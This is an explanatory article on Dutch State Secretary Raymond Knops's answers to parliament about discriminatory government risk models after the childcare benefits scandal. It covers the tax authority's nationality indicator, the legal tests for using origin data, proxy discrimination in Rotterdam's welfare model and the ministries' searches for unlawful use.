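# Raymond Knops's answers to the Dutch parliament on government algorithms after the childcare benefits scandal

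## The benefits scandal and the demands parliament made

In January 2021, the lower house of the Dutch parliament (the Tweede Kamer) demanded that government bodies get rid of discriminatory risk models. A risk model is a set of rules or a statistical model that scores people or applications to decide which ones officials check. The demand was a response to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. One risk model it used gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Over the following year, Raymond Knops, then State Secretary for the Interior (a junior minister in the cabinet), had to tell parliament where else in government such models existed and when officials could still use data on people's origins.

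### How parents lost the benefit

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' childcare costs. Poorer households get a larger share, up to 96% of the cost, while the richest get 33.3%, according to Amnesty International's *Xenofobe machines* (2021), a human rights report on the scandal. The tax authority pays in advance and works out afterwards how much each parent was entitled to. Parents who received too much must pay back the difference.

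In practice many parents had to pay back everything. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath about this in November 2020. Its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented injustice"), traced the practice to a choice made in 2009. Tax officials had asked the state's lawyer whether they could set the benefit at zero when a parent had not paid the required personal contribution. The lawyer recommended reducing the benefit and assessing each case individually, but thought a case could be made for setting it at zero. The tax authority chose zero, and later did the same for administrative slips such as a missing signature.

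Law professor Marseille told the committee that the courts would have accepted a proportional rule. A parent who could not account for 10% of the contribution would have lost 10% of the benefit, or €1,000 out of €10,000. Under the all-or-nothing rule, that parent owed the full €10,000. The poorest families generally owed the most because they had received the most. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the rule until October 2019.

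When the tax authority suspected a childcare agency of fraud, it made things worse by stopping the benefits of all the agency's clients and then checking each client extremely strictly. It did so even when investigators had concluded that the agency had committed no fraud. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" split between bad and good clients, but had no figures to support it.

The other practice was to refuse parents a payment plan suited to the family's income if officials thought they had acted with intent or gross negligence. These parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, and the tax authority could seize a car or force the sale of a home if they did not pay. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people were labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence from 2012 to 2019. A later sample suggested that by present standards the label was unjustified in 94% of cases,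 because officials had not recorded a proper reason, intent was not evident, or nobody had properly explained the decision to the parents.

By June 2021, some 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received compensation of €30,000 or more. It is unknown how many of them the risk model had selected. Amnesty explains in a companion document, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines*, that parents' files held no information on how or why the system had selected them.

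### The risk classification model

The tax authority used its "risk classification model" for childcare benefit and rent benefit from April 2013 to November 2019. The most detailed official account is *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), which the Tweede Kamer published. Alexandra van Huffelen, the finance state secretary responsible for benefits, wrote it in November 2021, after Amnesty's report had appeared and MPs had asked her to disclose the system.

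Every month, before paying out, the benefits system drafted decisions on what each household would receive. The model read in all of these drafts, along with the income, family situation and childcare costs they were based on. It added other data, such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address. Further indicators included the type of childcare, the distance between home and childcare, existing benefit debts and whether the applicant had a partner. The model used these to calculate a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that the application contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

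The algorithm was self-learning, which means that it derived its scoring rules from examples instead of using rules written by hand. Staff trained the model on thousands of past applications that officials had found to be correct or incorrect. From these, it calculated which characteristics were associated with errors, where the threshold lay and how heavily each one should count. It might find, for instance, that errors were more common when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home. A small personal contribution often raised the score considerably, while other values lowered it. Once officials had checked the applications that the model selected, the results were added as new examples. Staff also added some applications chosen at random. This was a sensible precaution, because a model that learns only from its own selections mostly gets better information about the kinds of people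 it already selects.

Officials then received as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to handle. They saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They checked each application against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. Hiding the score may have kept it from influencing officials' judgement, but it also left them unable to tell parents why their applications had been selected.

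New applicants waited for their money, sometimes for several months. Accounts differ on the effect for existing recipients. Amnesty describes a suspension of advance payments, whereas Van Huffelen wrote that these parents kept their old amount and missed only the increase they had asked for. If documents did not arrive, or the tax authority failed to record them properly, officials wrongly reduced the benefit. The checks were supposed to prevent large repayments later, but Van Huffelen conceded that they often caused them because the law was so strict.

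Nationality entered the model through an indicator called "Dutch nationality yes/no". Anyone with a Dutch passport counted as a "yes", even if they had a second nationality. A "no" raised the score by an amount that depended on the other indicators. Van Huffelen said staff had included the indicator because of the "Bulgarian fraud" of 2013, in which a gang had collected rent and healthcare benefits through false addresses, and because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator, also in 2013, and concluded after an explanation from the tax authority that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effect.

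As the model processed more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, the nationality indicator lost most of its predictive value. The tax authority removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. In July 2020 the Data Protection Authority, the independent Dutch privacy regulator, found that this use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. It had also been unnecessary, because less intrusive means were available.

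The government later argued to Amnesty International that a risk factor for Dutch citizenship was not a risk factor for nationality. Amnesty rejected this, and the argument seems unsound, because a model that scores people on whether they are Dutch scores them on nationality. Amnesty's further charge of ethnic profiling is more open to dispute. The regulator could not establish that the tax authority processed data on ethnicity, and held that nationality generally does not directly indicate ethnicity. Amnesty answered that shared nationality can be part of ethnicity under human rights treaties, and that the tax authority had used nationality to single out a social group.

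People without Dutch nationality, city dwellers, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. In her letter to the Tweede Kamer, Van Huffelen attributed part of this to the benefit itself, which pays most to people on low incomes, but she could not rule out that the model was also biased.

Officials also used nationality without any model. After a report of possible fraud by 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. A search of the government's risk models alone would miss a case like this.

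The tax authority shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because the model had no adequate data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of the dangers to the people concerned and the measures against them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use of personal data, requires a DPIA before any high-risk use. The tax authority's managers did not approve one until March 2021.

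### What the committee found

The parliamentary committee published its report on 17 December 2020 and concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed cabinet and parliament for passing a rigid law without a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. It found that the tax authority had treated the benefit as a mass process and had seen fraud in ordinary mistakes. The authority was also under financial pressure, because it received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recoup that money by reducing incorrect payments. The Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for the policy, had performed far below standard. The administrative courts had for years upheld a harsh practice that the law did not require.

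The committee said much less about the algorithm. Parliament had asked it to find out what ministers and senior officials knew about the fraud policy and what they did about it. Blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality fell outside that mandate, and the committee referred to the Data Protection Authority's investigation instead. The committee's answers to parliament's questions briefly describe the model and give the regulator's verdict on it. MPs therefore drew more on the regulator's work than on the committee's when they turned to data and risk models a month later.

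The model was also only one of several causes. Amnesty International itself calls risk profiling one of a series of government errors and notes that white Dutch parents were victims too. The model influenced which parents the tax authority scrutinized, but much of the damage came from what happened afterward. A parent picked at random would have faced the same all-or-nothing rule.

### Knops's office and its limits

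The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, the day it sent parliament its response to the report. A Dutch cabinet that has resigned stays on as a caretaker and handles current business until a new one takes over, which in this case took almost a year. Knops served at the Interior Ministry from October 2017 to January 2022, so he made most of his promises on algorithms as a member of a caretaker government.

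Knops signed his first answer to the motions on 29 January, and the Tweede Kamer published it as *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021). He also wrote on behalf of Kajsa Ollongren, the Minister of the Interior; Sander Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection; and the two state secretaries of Finance, which reflects how the cabinet had divided the work.

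Knops took on the government-wide inventory of data on nationality and related characteristics. He had also written the cabinet's reply to a recent study of government algorithms by the Court of Audit, which independently audits central government. The Court was working on common standards for checking algorithms with the government and its internal auditor, the Central Government Audit Service.

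Dekker was responsible for the legal framework for algorithms and would report on it separately. The finance state secretaries dealt with the tax authority, including its risk model and its register of suspected fraudsters, the FSV. Ollongren headed Knops's ministry and coordinated the cabinet's policy against discrimination.

Knops could organise a search through the ministries, but he did not run their systems, and each ministry reported separately. The justice minister, for example, sent parliament a report in July 2022, half a year after Knops had left, with the letter that the Tweede Kamer published as *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2022).

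### The four motions

On 19 January 2021 the Tweede Kamer debated the prime minister's statement and the committee's report. MPs tabled a series of motions, which are requests to the government that the house votes on. Motions do not legally bind ministers, but ignoring an adopted one has political consequences. Four of the motions tabled that day concerned discrimination and algorithms.

Lilian Marijnissen of the Socialist Party and her co-sponsors (no. 21) wanted a proposal before 1 March 2021 for removing "contaminated data, risk models and the use of nationality" from all government bodies. Jesse Klaver of the green party GroenLinks and his co-sponsors (no. 16) extended the demand to ethnicity and place of birth, and asked for a public register of the algorithms government bodies use. The house adopted Klaver's motion (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

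Taken literally, Marijnissen's text calls for an end to all use of nationality. Knops wrote more narrowly in his letter of steps the tax authority had taken against "improper use" of nationality. That phrase leaves room for proper use, and the cabinet later based its whole approach on a legal test for telling the two apart. Part of what Knops offered was not new. Before he answered the motions, the Ministry of Social Affairs was already listing where social security laws, procedures and risk models relied on nationality, and the cabinet had promised to extend that exercise to all of central government. Knops added ethnicity and place of birth, as Klaver had asked, and aimed to send a first outline by 1 March.

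Farid Azarkan of the DENK party introduced the other two motions. In no. 35 he asked for a legal framework for the use of artificial intelligence and algorithms by the agencies that carry out government policy. Dekker provided the substance of the reply. In no. 33 Azarkan called for a broad screening for discrimination and ethnic profiling. His co-sponsors on that motion were Rob Jetten and Femke Merel van Kooten-Arissen, who had sat on the committee that investigated the scandal.

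Knops answered no. 33 by pointing to a state commission on discrimination and racism that the cabinet intended to set up in 2021. According to his letter to the Tweede Kamer, the commission could carry out long-term research into racism in the Netherlands, make proposals and monitor the effects of policy. The cabinet had already said, both in its response to the committee's report and in the debate, that the commission's research would help to map and reduce discrimination by government.

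A research commission was a weaker offer than the screening the sponsors had asked for. A screening checks whether organisations discriminate now so that they can stop, whereas a commission works over years and still needs a minister to act on its proposals. The commission also came late, as the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme dates its creation to 2022, after Knops's departure. Its assignment still kept the link with the scandal by specifically emphasising discrimination by the government, and it has since completed its final report.

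## When a risk model may use nationality, ethnicity or place of birth

Knops gave his main answer to the Marijnissen motion in an Interior Ministry letter of 8 April 2021, written also on behalf of the two finance state secretaries and the Minister of Social Affairs (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2021). The cabinet took the motion to cover only unlawful or improper use of origin-related indicators in risk models. These are data fields that show or suggest where someone comes from, such as nationality, ethnicity or place of birth. Officials could keep using them if they had sufficient legal grounds.

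Knops wrote that ending all risk models would have too great an effect on supervision, enforcement and other government work. Ending all use of nationality would hamper international trade and services to diplomats, foreign students and expats, and would make some immigration work almost impossible.

An immigration service can hardly decide on a residence permit without knowing the applicant's nationality, but using nationality in that decision is different from using it in a risk model. The examples are a good reason not to take the motion literally, but they do little to support keeping nationality in risk models. The cabinet itself read the motion as covering only those models.

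MPs sent in written questions in May, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021). The liberal party D66 asked why the cabinet was interpreting the motion at all, and whether its reading followed the debate. Knops (2021) replied in July, in *Reactie op het verslag van het Schriftelijk Overleg*, that the cabinet shared the motion's aim and had only worked out some points. It had widened the search from three indicators to everything related to origin. "Contaminated data" has no legal definition, so the cabinet took it to mean the results of unlawful or improper models. Organisations would have to inform the people concerned and then correct or erase these results.

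Knops narrowed the motion with his remaining point, that the cabinet had said during the debate that it did not want to abolish risk models in advance. But the house adopted the motion after hearing this, so the statement is weak evidence of what MPs meant.

### The test and Knops's examples

To use these characteristics in a risk model, officials first need a legal basis, meaning legislation that permits them to process the data. They then need an objective justification for treating groups differently, which requires a legitimate aim, suitable and proportionate means, and no less harmful way of achieving that aim. Knops called use without a legal basis "unlawful" and use with a legal basis but no objective justification "improper".

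The term "improper use" understates the problem, because such use is also illegal. Article 1 of the Dutch constitution forbids discrimination, which includes treating people differently by origin without an objective justification. Knops counted Article 1 as part of the check on lawfulness when he answered questions from Don Ceder of the ChristenUnie and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party in June (Ceder, Leijten and Knops, 2021).

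In the same answers he gave three examples of good uses for risk models and data on origin. The most convincing is housing asylum seekers. The agency that runs the reception centres uses such data to avoid putting people in the same room if it knows their combination of ethnicities or nationalities is risky. Safety is a legitimate aim, and being given a different room does an asylum seeker little harm. Whether the practice passes the whole test depends on things Knops did not mention: which law lets the agency process ethnicity, how reliable its knowledge of risky combinations is, and whether it could do as well by asking residents or looking at earlier incidents.

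His second example was police work. The Police Data Act lets the police process nationality and place of birth only where their task requires it, and sets stricter conditions for ethnicity. Knops wrote that the data can help identify offenders, victims and witnesses, and prevent future victims. Searching for a suspect whom a witness has described would probably pass the test. But in that search the police start from a crime and a description, whereas a risk model picks out people who are not under concrete suspicion.

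The third example, policing a football match, has no bearing on nationality because the model uses no data on origin. It combines the hostility that clubs and police expect between supporters with the weather and the surroundings of the stadium, so that the municipality can better estimate how many officers it needs. The example does show why risk models in general are useful, which was Knops's purpose. He also argued that they use scarce staff better than random checks and spare people whose affairs are in order.

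None of the three examples is a model that selects people for a fraud check partly by their origin, as the tax authority's model did. MPs were worried about this kind of model, and Knops never gave an example of one that passed his test.

### A ban with exceptions

Ceder and Leijten proposed reversing the rule so that, by default, government bodies would not use nationality, ethnicity or place of birth in risk models. A minister could temporarily allow a specific service to use them for a specific task if it was really necessary.

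Knops refused, writing that the use of nationality, ethnicity or place of birth already had a basis in law where an objective justification existed. Each organisation was responsible for its own compliance, under a system of internal control, audits and supervision. The cabinet would talk to any organisation that fell short.

Both positions forbid the use of origin unless there is a good reason, but they differ in who judges that reason and when. Under the MPs' proposal, a service would have had to convince a minister before it started, and again when the permission ran out. Knops's rule let the service judge the reason itself, though others might review it later. The tax authority had used its nationality indicator for years on its own judgment, so the MPs had some reason to want more oversight.

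The Labour Party (PvdA) asked in May why ethnicity would ever be necessary. Knops repeated the legal test and said he did not want to say in advance which cases would pass. GroenLinks argued that nationality sometimes determines whether a person is entitled to something, but ethnicity and place of birth do not, and asked why those two should not be excluded from risk models altogether. Knops answered that this required a case-by-case assessment.

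Yet he answered another of the party's questions with a plain "yes", agreeing that a group's real or supposed over-representation in fraud or crime does not justify using its origin, and that neither does combining nationality with other characteristics.

A fraud model gives weight to a characteristic because it was over-represented among past errors or fraud cases. Knops's concession means that over-representation cannot justify using ethnicity in such a model, and it is hard to see what else could. He may have wanted to protect uses like the asylum example, but he could have exempted those and still excluded ethnicity from models that select people for checks.

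### What the GDPR forbids

Knops described the GDPR in three ways within five weeks. In June he told Ceder and colleagues that it forbids using nationality, ethnicity or place of birth unless this is objectively justified, proportionate and explainable. In July he told the PvdA that it allows nationality as an indicator in risk models, provided there is an objective justification in the form of a legal basis. In the same document he told GroenLinks that the GDPR has no general ban on profiling, that processing must be fair and so must not discriminate, and that the regulation in principle forbids processing data on race or ethnicity.

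The answer to GroenLinks is the accurate one. Under Article 6 of the GDPR, any use of personal data needs one of six legal grounds. Article 9 also bans processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with a closed list of exceptions. It does not name nationality or place of birth, but they can fall under the ban when they reveal someone's ethnic origin. Objective justification comes from equal treatment law and is not one of Article 9's exceptions. It matters under the GDPR because Article 5 requires processing to be lawful and fair.

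The June answer was too strict about nationality and place of birth, because the GDPR has no separate ban on using them. It was also too lenient about ethnicity, since a good reason alone does not lift the ban in Article 9. The answer to the PvdA combined the two steps that were separate in Knops's own test. This mattered because officials in every ministry would have to apply these rules to their own models.

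GroenLinks also asked whether general powers, such as those in police or immigration law, were specific enough to serve as a legal basis for risk profiles. Knops replied that the rules were clear and that each organisation had to make sure it complied. He did agree that an organisation must make a separate assessment if it wants to use data for a purpose other than the one it collected them for.

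### Proxies and the Rotterdam model

A model with no field for origin can still disadvantage people of foreign origin if it uses a proxy, a characteristic that tends to go together with origin. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination when it has no objective justification. Rotterdam's model for detecting welfare fraud became the test case in April 2021, after the city's audit office had criticised it. Two GroenLinks MPs questioned the government, and Knops replied (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021).

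The city's developers had looked for patterns in past investigations of welfare recipients, then tested whether the model could predict irregular payments in investigations they had set aside. The city invited people with a high estimated risk to an interview and only then assessed whether they were entitled to their benefit.

Knops passed on the city's statement that this was not a self-learning algorithm, because a person was always involved in developing it. The city may have meant that the model did not update itself. But its scoring rules, like those in the tax authority's model, came from past data, so old patterns of selection could carry over into new scores.

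The audit office used speaking ability as its example of a proxy. If past investigations had found more irregularities among people who spoke poor Dutch, the model would raise the score of everyone who spoke poor Dutch. The city would then invite more people born abroad, even though the model had no information on where they were born.

Knops accepted that such variables can make a model biased and that they are harder to recognise than a field for nationality. He cited the city's internal auditors, who had found that the developers had thought carefully about bias. The model used no protected characteristics such as nationality, it ran on pseudonymised data, and staff screened the results to prevent unnecessary investigations. Of these safeguards, only the screening could address a proxy, because speaking ability can still reflect nationality when nationality is left out, and pseudonymising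 the data does not change a person's score.

A better check for discrimination would compare how often the model selects people of different origins. That requires data on origin, which the GDPR restricts. Knops acknowledged the difficulty and said the cabinet would create a legal basis for using sensitive data, under strict conditions, to prevent discrimination by algorithms.

The MPs also asked how the Rotterdam model related to the SyRI judgment of 5 February 2020. SyRI was a national system that combined data from many government bodies to detect fraud, and the district court in The Hague had ruled against it. In Knops's reading, the court had found the intrusion on privacy disproportionate but had not rejected fraud detection by algorithm as such. The public could not tell which facts raised a person's risk, how the model worked or how the government had validated it. People had no clear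 way to check their data, no independent party oversaw the system as a whole, and it was unclear whether anyone had dealt with the risk of discrimination.

This reading is sound, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later cited the same judgment as confirmation that risk profiling is allowed in principle. But Knops drew few conclusions from it about Rotterdam's model. He acknowledged that the audit office had raised the same concerns about transparency and validation. Yet when the MPs asked him to halt the model, he answered that municipalities were responsible for obeying the law.

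In July, Knops agreed with GroenLinks that postcodes can also lead to discrimination. But for the sake of progress, he advised against widening the investigation for the time being to the discriminatory effects of risk models in general. He wrote that the investigation already covered all origin-related indicators and that the motion gave priority to those.

The search was already large, so the concern about delay was reasonable. The drawback was that officials would look for suspicious fields and not for unequal results. They would find "place of birth", and they might find postcodes if someone thought to count them as related to origin. They could easily miss a model that used speaking ability, income and family size.

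### Stricter standards since 2021

The cabinet's position shifted before Knops left. On 14 December 2021 Minister Ollongren responded to the Institute's first framework for risk profiles in a letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2021). She listed three uses that can never be justified: a profile aimed at a single origin or nationality, a profile in which race is the only or decisive criterion, and any direct use of race in checks on benefits. Race in this legal sense includes ethnicity. Ollongren noted that the highest social security court was less strict about benefit checks. She still rejected a complete ban, but she ruled out uses that Knops had left to case-by-case assessment five months earlier.

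In February 2023 the appeal court in The Hague ruled that the border police discriminated when they used ethnicity as one of their reasons for checking someone. According to Amnesty International (2025), the cabinet wrongly maintained afterwards that selecting people by race or nationality could still be permissible in some situations.

In its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) supported Knops on one point, advising that government bodies need no specific law for automated risk selection if an official meaningfully reviews each case before it has consequences for the person. It attached conditions that Knops's test had not spelled out. Organisations must examine and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. The official must also understand how the selection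 works and how it influences the decision. The officials who checked childcare benefit could not have done so, because they saw neither a score nor a reason.

In January 2025, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights) went further in its *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering*. The framework covers profiles that select people for checks without concrete information about an offence, so most of Knops's examples fall outside it.

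| | Knops, June and July 2021 | College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Case by case | Never as a direct criterion |
| Nationality | With a legal basis and objective justification | Only if citizenship itself matters to the offence, and then with objective justification |
| Place of birth | Case by case | Usually a proxy, which needs objective justification |
| Language ability and postcode | Can discriminate | Known proxies, which need objective justification |
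| Unequal effects | No general investigation for now | Regular statistical checks |

For nationality, the Institute gives the example of checks on international sanctions against a country. A statistical link with offences is not enough. The justification test is also more demanding than Knops's summary of it. An organisation must show that its profile finds more violations than random checks, and should test it first without imposing penalties. An alternative that discriminates less counts as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well.

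It would be unfair to hold Knops to all of this, because part of it rests on later judgments. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the government said that the norms for automated risk selection had not yet settled. But the College voor de Rechten van de Mens traces the rule against using ethnicity as the only or decisive criterion to a European Court of Human Rights judgment of 2005, so Knops could have stated at least that rule when GroenLinks asked.

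By March 2025 the government was willing to put the burden of proof on those who wanted to use risk profiling, as Ceder and Leijten had wanted. MPs had tabled a motion to allow it only where objective and transparent research had shown it to be effective, necessary and proportionate in the specific case, with a guarantee against discrimination. In a letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), State Secretary Szabó raised no objection and left the decision to the house. Unlike the 2021 proposal, the motion covered all risk profiling and did not require a minister's permission.

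Practice has changed more slowly. In June 2026 the government reported that public services had taken first steps to test their selection tools for discrimination, but not yet systematically (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, 2026). The government was still exploring when they could use sensitive data for such tests. It also planned research into whether a specific legal basis for risk selection would protect people better, which reopens the question GroenLinks had put to Knops. The tax authority was using more than 100 selection tools in 2025. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that year that it had serious concerns about whether the tax authority could show an objective justification for their criteria.

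## The search for unlawful models and data in the ministries

In his letter to the Tweede Kamer of 8 April 2021, Knops proposed a three-step search for unlawful models and data. Each ministry would first list where origin-related indicators played a role, then test whether each use was unlawful or improper, and finally stop the uses that failed the test and clean up the data they had produced.

### The three steps and their limits

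The inventory had three tracks. Lawyers would check where legislation in the ministry's field dealt with data on origin. Officials would then check the ministry's processing register, the list of its uses of personal data that the GDPR requires it to keep. They would also search their own organisation for risk models that used data on origin, which might turn up models missing from the register.

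In the second step, each organisation's lawyers would test the inventory's findings. They could consult the Data Protection Authority or the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights if in doubt. In the third step, the organisation would stop any unlawful or improper use, find out who it had shared the results with, inform the people concerned and correct or erase the data.

Ministries ran their own inventories under their own project leaders, and organisations handled their own clean-up. Knops coordinated the test so that everyone would use the same definitions and criteria, and reported overall progress to parliament. Finance and Social Affairs already had investigations under way and continued them separately.

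The Marijnissen motion had called for a search of all of government, but Knops told the Tweede Kamer in October that the search was limited to data processing under the GDPR and the laws on police and judicial data. This left out processing under the intelligence services' own law and some processing that carries out international treaties. The search included municipalities and other authorities only where they carried out national policy.

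He also narrowed the third step. In April he had promised that people whose data had been misused would hear about it. By October, the plan was for ministries to inform only those who had suffered consequences, and only if this did not harm an ongoing investigation or reveal who had reported the problem.

### The dispute over pace and completeness

Knops warned that some ministries might need the next cabinet's full term to finish the search. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021) contains MPs' objections and his July replies. The VVD, the largest party in parliament, asked whether the ministries could finish within a year.

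Knops would not commit to the VVD's target. He expected the justice, education and health ministries to take longest because they probably made the most use of risk models with personal data. Staff were also scarce because of the coronavirus crisis and the work that followed the benefits scandal. He based his estimate on the investigations at Finance and Social Affairs. But Social Affairs had started its inventory in June 2020 and delivered it in July 2021, so the target was demanding but not unreasonable.

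The PvdA wanted deadlines for organisations to have clean data, but Knops had none to give. The party also suggested that a few officials could work across ministries to identify obvious cases of improper use, which ministers could then clean up quickly. Knops answered that the inventory needed specialists who knew each ministry's processes and systems, so a central team would add little. He had set one up only for coordination and legal support.

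D66 asked Knops to guarantee an exhaustive overview of unlawful and improper use. He replied only that he had asked his colleagues to carry out the inventory and inform the House. He conceded that no ministry had a central map of all its systems, processes and the links between them. This made a guarantee hard to give, because without such a map officials could not show that they had searched everywhere.

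The same party wanted to involve the Data Protection Authority and the Institute while the ministries were still working out how to measure improper use. Knops preferred to leave the first check to each organisation's data protection officer, an internal supervisor required by the GDPR. The ministries would apply the same law as the regulators and contact them if there was reason to.

In *Vragen van de leden Ceder (ChristenUnie) en Leijten (SP)* (Ceder, Leijten and Knops, 2021), the two MPs asked whether unlawful and improper use could continue over the coming years. Knops conceded that it could continue during the search. He planned to instruct staff on how to record data properly and what to do if they came across misuse, and he expected these instructions to keep the misuse from going on for years. The MPs' proposed ban would not have had to wait for the search, because officials know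 which models they use.

Ceder and Leijten also pointed out that a processing register must always be up to date, and asked why the ministries needed half a year just to estimate how long the search would take. Knops agreed that registers must be up to date, but the tax authority's was incomplete, and he could not say whether the others were in order.

Knops changed the date for the ministries' plans several times. In April he promised them for the end of the year. In June and July he spoke of the autumn, with drafts ready in the summer. In October he moved the date to December, and the plans reached the Tweede Kamer on 6 January 2022, days before he left office. Some ministries had started their inventories before their plans were finished, so the delay did not hold up all of the work.

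Seven plans covered eight ministries. General Affairs (the prime minister's ministry) and Foreign Affairs sent none because they were about to finish their searches. Social Affairs had already reported, and Finance was reporting through its own recovery programme.

### The missing assessment framework

In April Knops had written that the difference between proper and improper use must be objectively measurable, so that parliament could compare the results. In July he promised a central assessment framework that would translate the law for this purpose. He told D66 that all ministries would use it, but told the PvdA only that organisations could use it. Three months later he wrote that he and the Minister for Legal Protection had concluded that existing law offered enough guidance.

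Stephan van Baarle of DENK asked about the framework in a debate in March 2022, and Van Huffelen, who had succeeded Knops, promised to share it. In May she wrote to the Tweede Kamer that the framework consisted of existing law, such as the GDPR. Ministries could also use other instruments, including the Institute's framework for risk profiles, but did not have to. An annex to her letter, the Ministerie van BZK's *Afgeronde en lopende toezeggingen in relatie tot Motie#21*, lists her promise as fulfilled.

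The ministries had no shared framework beyond the law that already applied to everyone, so each had to work out for itself what counted as improper. The interior ministry chose the Institute's framework. The justice ministry told its organisations that people should normally know about the use of their data, and that unequal treatment needs an objective justification. The education ministry looked at what was "socially acceptable".

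Two MPs, Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 and Leijten, followed the operation for parliament's digital affairs committee. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de rapporteurs* (2023), they objected that the education ministry had not explained how it tested social acceptability, and noted that people disagree about what is acceptable. Their objection is sound. Social acceptability is also not part of the test Knops had set out, and a widely accepted practice can still be discriminatory.

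### What the ministries found

The justice ministry had the most to report. In July 2022 its minister told the Tweede Kamer that 61 organisations had taken part in the search. They had found five risk models involving data on origin and one tool that resembled a risk model.

Two of the models were police checklists that officers filled in by hand. One used nationality and ethnicity to help them judge early whether a report pointed to human trafficking and how urgent it was. The other was for people with disturbed behaviour who might harm themselves or others, and recorded place of birth only to identify them. The police concluded that they did not need these data and stopped using them.

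The immigration service had recorded the origin of company directors in a model that estimated whether companies would break the rules. According to the minister, the algorithm did not use this information, and the service had not acted against any company because of it.

The organisations approved the remaining three uses. The probation service's tool for recognising terrorism and radicalisation can give weight to a person's origin. A supervisor of notaries and bailiffs may come across data on origin in the client files it checks. The prosecution service's tool estimates how likely a suspect is to be impossible to find.

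The minister defended the prosecution tool by writing that prosecutors and judges must consider all relevant circumstances and that flight risk is a ground for pre-trial detention. This argument concerns the legal basis, but an objective justification would also require evidence that origin helps to predict which suspects will flee, and that prosecutors could not predict this as well from less sensitive facts, such as whether the suspect has a fixed address.

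Outside risk models, 20 of the 61 organisations used no data on origin beyond what the law requires for staff records. Four others found that some of their use of such data was not strictly necessary. By February 2023, when Van Huffelen sent the third progress report to the Tweede Kamer, the justice organisations had ended 11 uses of origin-related data, three of them in risk models. She also summarised what other ministries had found.

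| Ministry | Results sent to parliament | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General Affairs | July 2022 | No risk models and no active collection of data on origin |
| Justice | July and October 2022 | 11 uses ended, three of them in risk models |
| Interior | November 2022 | 50 processes with data on origin, none in risk models; three might need changes |
| Infrastructure | December 2022 | No risk models with data on origin; all other uses approved |
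| Education | January 2023 | One unit with data on origin in a risk model; all uses approved |
| Economic Affairs and Agriculture | January and February 2023 | No risk models with data on origin; no unlawful or improper use |
| Foreign Affairs and Defence | Still to come | Not yet complete |

Van Huffelen wrote that the ministries had finished their inventories well within the time allowed. This is fair by Knops's estimate of a full cabinet term. It is less true of his former ministry, the Ministerie van BZK, whose results he had promised for the second quarter of 2022. The ministry's *Uitstelbericht rapportage resultaten inventarisatie gebruik van afkomstgerelateerde persoonsgegevens in risicomodellen* (2022) announced a delay in August, and the ministry reported in November.

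In October 2021 Knops told parliament that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs had concluded that it processed no data unlawfully or improperly, including in visa applications. But by February 2023 the ministry was examining short-stay visas more closely, and in late 2024 the Data Protection Authority was formally investigating the ministry's risk model for them. The regulator's discussions with the ministry had begun separately from the search.

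The two rapporteurs also doubted that the search was complete. The Interior Ministry had first included the intelligence service AIVD and then dropped it. The Infrastructure Ministry had said it would look at 25 more public bodies but did not mention them in its results. Economic Affairs and Agriculture had left out camera images.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs answered similar questions in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), more than a year after MPs had asked them. Its search had left out several outside bodies, including the research organisation TNO, because they did not fall under the general law on autonomous public bodies. It had also skipped two directorates-general set up during the search, which the ministry promised to examine. The minister could not rule out that the search had missed old systems, policy rules or rare exceptions. The PvdA and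 GroenLinks considered this too little to carry out the Klaver motion. The minister pointed to the ministry's privacy policy and its work on registering algorithms.

### What the auditors found

Van Baarle had proposed a motion for an external check on the clean-up. The house rejected it, but Van Huffelen had the Central Government Audit Service (Auditdienst Rijk) check the clean-up anyway. Its report, *Rode draden rapportage uitvoering Motie#21* (2024), covers ten ministries and leaves out Finance and Social Affairs. The auditors asked how each ministry had tried to make its search accurate and complete. They did not investigate whether the inventories were accurate or complete, and they gave no formal assurance.

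The auditors found that all ministries had taken some precautions, but the depth of the work varied widely. At some ministries, a single official did it alongside their normal job. Ministries with more staff could check more thoroughly, and the auditors suggested that officials from one ministry could help colleagues at another. This partly supports the PvdA's idea. Knops was right that the inventory needed specialists, but not every ministry had enough to spare.

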